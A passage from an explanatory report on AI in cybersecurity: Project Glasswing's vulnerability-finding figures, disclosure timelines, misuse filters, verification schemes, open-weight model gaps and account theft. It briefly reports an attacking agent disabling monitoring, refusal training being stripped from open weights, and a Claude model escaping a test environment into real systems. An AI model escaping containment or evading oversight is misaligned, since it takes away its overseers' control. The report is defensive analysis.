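| Discovery | An alert after 20 minutes, but nobody reads it until morning | The person on call suspends the account after 35 minutes |
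| Lateral Movement | Security software stops them, except on two machines without it | It stops them everywhere |
| Exfiltration | Dummy data leaves the network without an alert | The network blocks the transfer |

In the second test, the testers continue after the account is suspended so that the company can also check its later defences. They start inside the network because an attacker may find another way in, and the company needs to know what would happen then.

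Before the first test, the company might have counted Discovery as covered because it had an alert for it. Only the test showed that nobody would read the alert in time. Teams that mark off ATT&CK techniques in a table can easily miss this because the table doesn't record who acts on an alert or how quickly.

Slow response may often be a bigger problem than poor detection. The attack Unit 42 investigated used more than 50 techniques. If each of 50 techniques had an independent 5% chance of setting off an alert, 92% of such attacks would set off at least one. In practice the chances aren't independent, because an agent that switches off the monitoring removes many of them at once. Still, a company with a reasonable number of alerts may gain more from answering them faster than from adding others.

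Companies can also use agents to test their defenses. ARTEX's developer intended it for this, and an agent can check many more systems than a human team in the same time. TrustedSec warns that running such a framework gives attackers new ways to get in, and that an agent may not cover everything even after many hours of testing. The British government plans a similar national system, Cyber Shield, which would pair "red" agents that look for weaknesses with "blue" agents that defend against attacks in real time, according to The Record. It has no published results yet.

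### What small organisations can do

A business with 20 employees can't have its own security team on call every night, and it may not have anyone who reads security alerts at all. But it has fewer systems to protect and can often change them more quickly than a large company. These steps would probably help most:

- List everything it has on the internet, including old websites and remote-access tools, and switch off what it doesn't need.
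- Turn on automatic updates. An update that occasionally breaks something is usually less harmful than a flaw left open for six weeks.
- Use passkeys or physical security keys for email, banking and administrator accounts.
- Keep a backup that is normally disconnected and try to restore it once or twice a year.
- Pay a monitoring service that works at night, and agree in writing on what it may disconnect without asking.

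The last step is the most expensive, but the others mainly make a break-in less likely and do little to stop one that has started. A small business also depends heavily on its suppliers, as the ConnectWise customers did. It can ask its IT provider who answers alerts overnight, how quickly they can cut off an account, and when they last practised doing so.

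## Restricting attackers' access to AI and giving defenders a head start

A company can install a patch only after somebody has found the flaw and written a fix. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing to get more flaws found and fixed early. Anthropic gave selected defenders first access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and withheld it from general release.

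### Who got the model

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists launch partners including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Cisco, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft and Nvidia. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic offered them and others up to $100 million in usage credits. About 50 organisations had access at first, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in June that about 150 more would join. By then the first partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws.

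Anthropic's Project Glasswing is a staged release, in which vetted users get a model first and everyone else gets it later or not at all. Anthropic expected other models to catch up and wanted defenders to find the flaws before attackers had a comparable model. Simon Willison, a developer with no part in the project, found the argument convincing and expected such abilities to spread before long (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*).

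Choosing large technology companies makes sense because a fix in Windows or a popular browser protects everyone who installs it. This choice does much less to protect the supplier portals and old employee applications that ARTEX is good at finding, because Microsoft will not scan those.

Anthropic has also limited later Mythos models to vetted organisations. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that US export controls made Mythos 5 unavailable for a period. The company then restored it for a set of US organisations with the government's approval. Defenders who rely on one restricted model can evidently lose it at short notice.

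### From a suspected flaw to a patch

Besides helping its partners, Anthropic scans open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse, and reports flaws to the maintainers who look after each program. Claude first produces a list of suspected flaws. Six outside security firms then try to reproduce them, judge how serious they are and write reports on the real ones. Anthropic also sends some findings to maintainers directly, without this check. Anthropic (2026) publishes the running totals on a dashboard:

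| Stage | Flaws by 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Suspected by Claude | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Of the reported flaws, 1,862 had gone through the outside firms and Anthropic sent the other 3,225 directly, so the stages don't form a single sequence. Many confirmed flaws hadn't been reported yet because nobody had time.

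Anthropic also keeps a public ledger, where it publishes a hash for each flaw it plans to report. The hash is a kind of digital fingerprint that reveals nothing about the flaw. When Anthropic later publishes the details, anyone can compute the hash again and confirm that Anthropic hasn't changed the record since publishing the hash.

### Has Glasswing fixed 217 flaws or 629?

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, reviewed the ledger's 7,349 entries and excluded 1,654 duplicates and 419 that Anthropic had withdrawn. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the remaining entries included 217 flaws marked as fixed, another 4,866 reported to maintainers, and 193 not yet reported.

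In *Glasswing*, the German trade journalist Patrick Cornelißen (2026) compares this count with the dashboard. Cornelißen explains that 217 is the number of ledger entries marked "fixed", while 629 counts every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, even if they never answered the report. The larger number is therefore the better measure of repairs, and it means maintainers had patched about 12% of the reported flaws, compared with 4% by Garrity's count.

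Neither figure includes the fixes that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco make to their own products, because they don't appear in the ledger. These fixes may be the larger part of the project's benefit, but outsiders can't measure them.

In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Garrity points out that Anthropic added almost 12,000 suspected flaws between early September and early November but marked only 15 more as fixed. Over the same period, the number of duplicates rose from two to more than 1,600. He could attribute only 442 of the year's officially numbered flaws to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the total, and attackers had exploited two of those.

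More than half of the reports in the November ledger had been added since September, so many maintainers had probably had less than the customary 90 days to respond. But that can't explain all the missing patches. In September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) counted about 2,300 flaws as reported or fixed. Even if all 629 patches were for those flaws, nearly three quarters of them would still be unpatched.

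Attackers exploited two of the 442 flaws, when we would expect about six at the 1.4% rate for flaws in general. The low number could mean that the flaws are of little use to attackers, as Garrity suspects, or that defenders fixed them in time, which was the purpose of the project.

The duplicates are more worrying for Anthropic. The sudden jump in their number probably reflects a clean-up of the ledger, but a duplicate can also mean that someone else found the flaw first. In June, VulnCheck had already noticed several patches that predated Anthropic's reports. If another well-intentioned researcher can find a flaw within months, an attacker can too.

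Both sides have a commercial interest. Cornelißen notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and ends its critique with an advertisement, and Anthropic wants companies to buy its models for security work.

### How often the reports are right

Anthropic states that 94.2% of the flaws checked by outside firms were real. Those checks covered only about 17% of the suspected flaws. A flaw also counted as real even if someone had already reported it or the maintainer saw no reason to fix it. Anthropic calls the number of patches a more reliable measure of impact, though a slow one.

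The results for curl, a program that transfers data for many other programs, were much worse. By early November, its maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, had received 45 reports from Anthropic and assessed 25. Poireault writes that 19 of those weren't vulnerabilities and six were of low severity.

VulnCheck links the curl reports to OSS Scanner, a free service that Anthropic launched in October for projects that ask for it. *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* (Kovacs, 2026) explains that OSS Scanner sends reports that no person has reviewed, so its results don't contradict a rate measured on checked findings. The results also come from only one project, which is a small sample, but they give some idea of how much work the outside firms save maintainers.

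Unreliable severity ratings are another problem. Cornelißen cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of findings as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. If maintainers can't trust these ratings, they have to read every report to find the urgent ones.

### Why finding outpaces fixing

Models can now find flaws much faster than people can deal with them. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that models found under 20% of the flaws in CyberGym, an academic test, at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. A company can run a thousand copies of a model at once, but each fix still needs somebody who knows the program to reproduce the problem, decide how much it matters, change the code without breaking anything else and release a new version. Anthropic identified this human work as the bottleneck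 in its first progress update.

Suppose a volunteer has five hours a week for security reports and each report takes three hours. A batch of 45 would take 27 weeks, and the model that produced it could produce another long before then. False reports take almost as much time as real ones. In May, according to Cornelißen, Stenberg spent hours on five supposedly confirmed findings and found one low-severity flaw. Since late October, curl has accepted low- and medium-severity reports only as public issues, because it was getting too many.

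*Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) listed 1,596 reported flaws and 97 patched ones as of 22 May. By 2 November there were 3,491 more reports and 532 more patches, or about 21 reports and three patches a day. At that speed, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the backlog even if Anthropic reported no more flaws. The share of reported flaws that had been patched is rising slowly, though, and doubled from 6% to 12% over this period.

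The obvious alternative is to check more carefully and report fewer flaws. Cornelißen runs a small AI scanning project that has reported 120 flaws, all checked beforehand, and says maintainers have fixed 80% of them. He is promoting his own method, and 96 repairs are far fewer than 629, but a maintainer would surely prefer his reports.

Patches also have to reach users. Lee (2026) found in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that a downloadable model could exploit Firefox flaws whose fixes were public but not yet in the version people had installed.

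### Shorter deadlines

When researchers report a flaw, they usually promise to keep it secret for a fixed period so the maintainer can fix it before attackers learn of it. The deadline also pressures maintainers who would otherwise ignore the report. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts this period from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting with reports sent in January 2027. If attackers are already using a flaw, the limit remains seven days.

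Anthropic's reason is that flaws no longer stay secret for 90 days, because a flaw that one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another. Suppose attackers have a 10% chance each month of finding a particular flaw on their own. Fixing it after one month instead of three would cut the chance that they find it before the fix from 27% to 10%.

But if the fix isn't ready after a month, publishing the flaw reveals it to attackers while they can still exploit it. So the shorter deadline helps only if it makes maintainers faster, and the backlog suggests that many of them lack time rather than motivation. Anthropic plans to include a patch or workaround with its reports where it can, agree on a pace with maintainers before sending large batches, and allow longer for software that is hard to update. It also exempts findings that no person has reviewed. It won't be clear whether this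 is enough until the first deadlines expire in early 2027.

### Filters, bans and verified users

The idea is to give defenders a better model and keep attackers from using it, or at least catch them when they do.

AI companies mostly screen requests and answers with automated classifiers. A classifier can block a request immediately or flag the account for an investigator, who may ban it. Bans come only after an account has been misused. Anthropic banned all 832 accounts in its misuse study, but GTG-1002 had been attacking organisations for up to two weeks before anyone noticed.

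Blocking is faster but less precise, since attackers and defenders often make the same requests. Suppose people send 100,000 requests about exploiting flaws, 1% of them from attackers. A filter that blocks 95% of the attackers' requests and 5% of everyone else's would stop 950 malicious requests and 4,950 legitimate ones. For example, commercial models refused to help Hugging Face's staff analyse the log of an attack on their company.

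Verification schemes avoid this problem by checking who the user is. Security professionals can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program for safeguards that permit legitimate defensive work. Anthropic merged the programme with Glasswing in October 2026 to create three tiers of access, according to Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*. That month it also began working with 11 firms to bring Claude to the defenders of industrial systems.

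Like Anthropic, OpenAI requires organisations to register before they can use its models with the greatest hacking ability, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. OpenAI's November 2026 document *Managing frontier AI risk* adds a review each time a model moves from research to staff use and then to release. OpenAI lets the public use GPT-6.2 Astra with safeguards, although it considers the model to have reached its "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, by contrast, announced on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company has paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve.

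Models that are already public remain available during the pause, so attackers can still get whatever help those models provide. The pause also implies that Anthropic doesn't trust its current filters with its next models. OpenAI is taking the bigger risk by relying on filters, but far more defenders benefit from its models in the meantime.

Google is both a competitor and a Glasswing partner. Its threat analysts publish reports on attackers who misuse its Gemini models, and they say Google disables the accounts it catches. Detecting and banning attackers this way leaves the models available to those Google hasn't caught yet.

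### How long the head start lasts

All of these controls work only if the company runs the model itself. Once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can run a private copy. AISI notes that the developer can then no longer monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model, and that users can often easily remove the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests.

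Several teams have measured how far such open-weight models trail the best closed ones at hacking. In July, AISI estimated a gap of four to seven months. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found that the open-weight GLM-5.2, released in June, matched a closed model from February. In October, the research organisation Epoch AI estimated a gap of six to seven months (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that a Chinese model, whose weights became public in November, had matched Anthropic's June model on three new ranges, though neither completed AISI's hardest range.

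These estimates agree well, given that the teams used different tests. They suggest that restricting a new model gives defenders roughly half a year. Glasswing gave them slightly less. About five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that similarly capable models "have now arrived". They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's maker, Z.ai, but the independent estimates support their timing. In early September, the public ledger listed only 202 flaws as fixed.

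So defenders had time to find thousands of flaws, but far too little time to repair most of those in open-source software. Giving defenders more access won't change this by itself. Paying maintainers, or paying people to write and test patches for them, would probably add more protection than giving scanners to another hundred organisations.

Z.ai also used a staged release, giving vetted security partners only two weeks to evaluate GLM-5.3 before it published the weights. Two weeks may be enough to warn people, but it is shorter than any of Anthropic's new deadlines for unexploited flaws.

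Banning open-weight models would hurt defenders such as Hugging Face, which needed one to investigate its break-in. Even so, some supporters of open models have become less comfortable with them. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) says the risks began to materialise with October's wave of serious flaws, although he sees the heavy workload of emergency responders as a sign that the system is working.

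### Stolen accounts

Attackers who want a better model than the open ones can use someone else's account. The ransomware attacker in Unit 42's investigation ran agents on AI models that the victim was paying for, and the NCSC links part of the rise in attacks to illegally resold access. To the AI company, this activity appears to come from an existing customer with an account history.

Verification may make account theft a worse problem, because a verified penetration tester's account has fewer filters than an ordinary one and so is worth more to a thief. The companies that run such schemes should do more than check identity at sign-up. They could require physical security keys, limit an account to the customer's own network and ask questions when a firm that tests hospitals suddenly starts scanning banks. These measures also annoy honest users, and a small security firm may switch to an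 open-weight model to avoid them.

The controls are still worth having because they delay most attackers' access to the strongest models by some months and produce the records that revealed GTG-1002.

### What companies and governments tell each other

AI companies and the victims of attacks share less information with each other than they could. A company that bans an attacker has information the victims need, and a victim may hold evidence that would help the company find the attacker's other accounts. Governments share technical details of attacks, as the FBI did when it published addresses linked to ARTEX. AISI and CAISI publish what new models can do, which gives defenders some warning of what attackers will have next. AI companies publish case studies, often months after the events, and have begun to disclose their own accidents. For example, Anthropic's *Security* page lists a July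 2026 report on three cases in which a Claude model got out of a test environment and accessed real systems.

Most of this sharing is voluntary, and the most useful details tend to travel privately, as Anthropic's technical indicators did after the GTG-1002 campaign.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, signed on 9 November 2026, is a broader effort. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing of their models "where appropriate". The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* reports that the text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk.

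The missing deadline matters a great deal for intrusions. A signer could wait six weeks to send an alert and still keep its promise, while the ransomware attack that Unit 42 investigated was over in less than 10 hours. Late alerts still help against tools that attackers reuse, such as ARTEX, but they don't help the first victims.

The signers also don't include the United States, whose agencies publish some of the most detailed warnings about AI-run attacks, or Google, whose incident responders investigate many of them. China didn't sign either, so alerts may not reach the Chinese companies whose models attackers most often connect to ARTEX.
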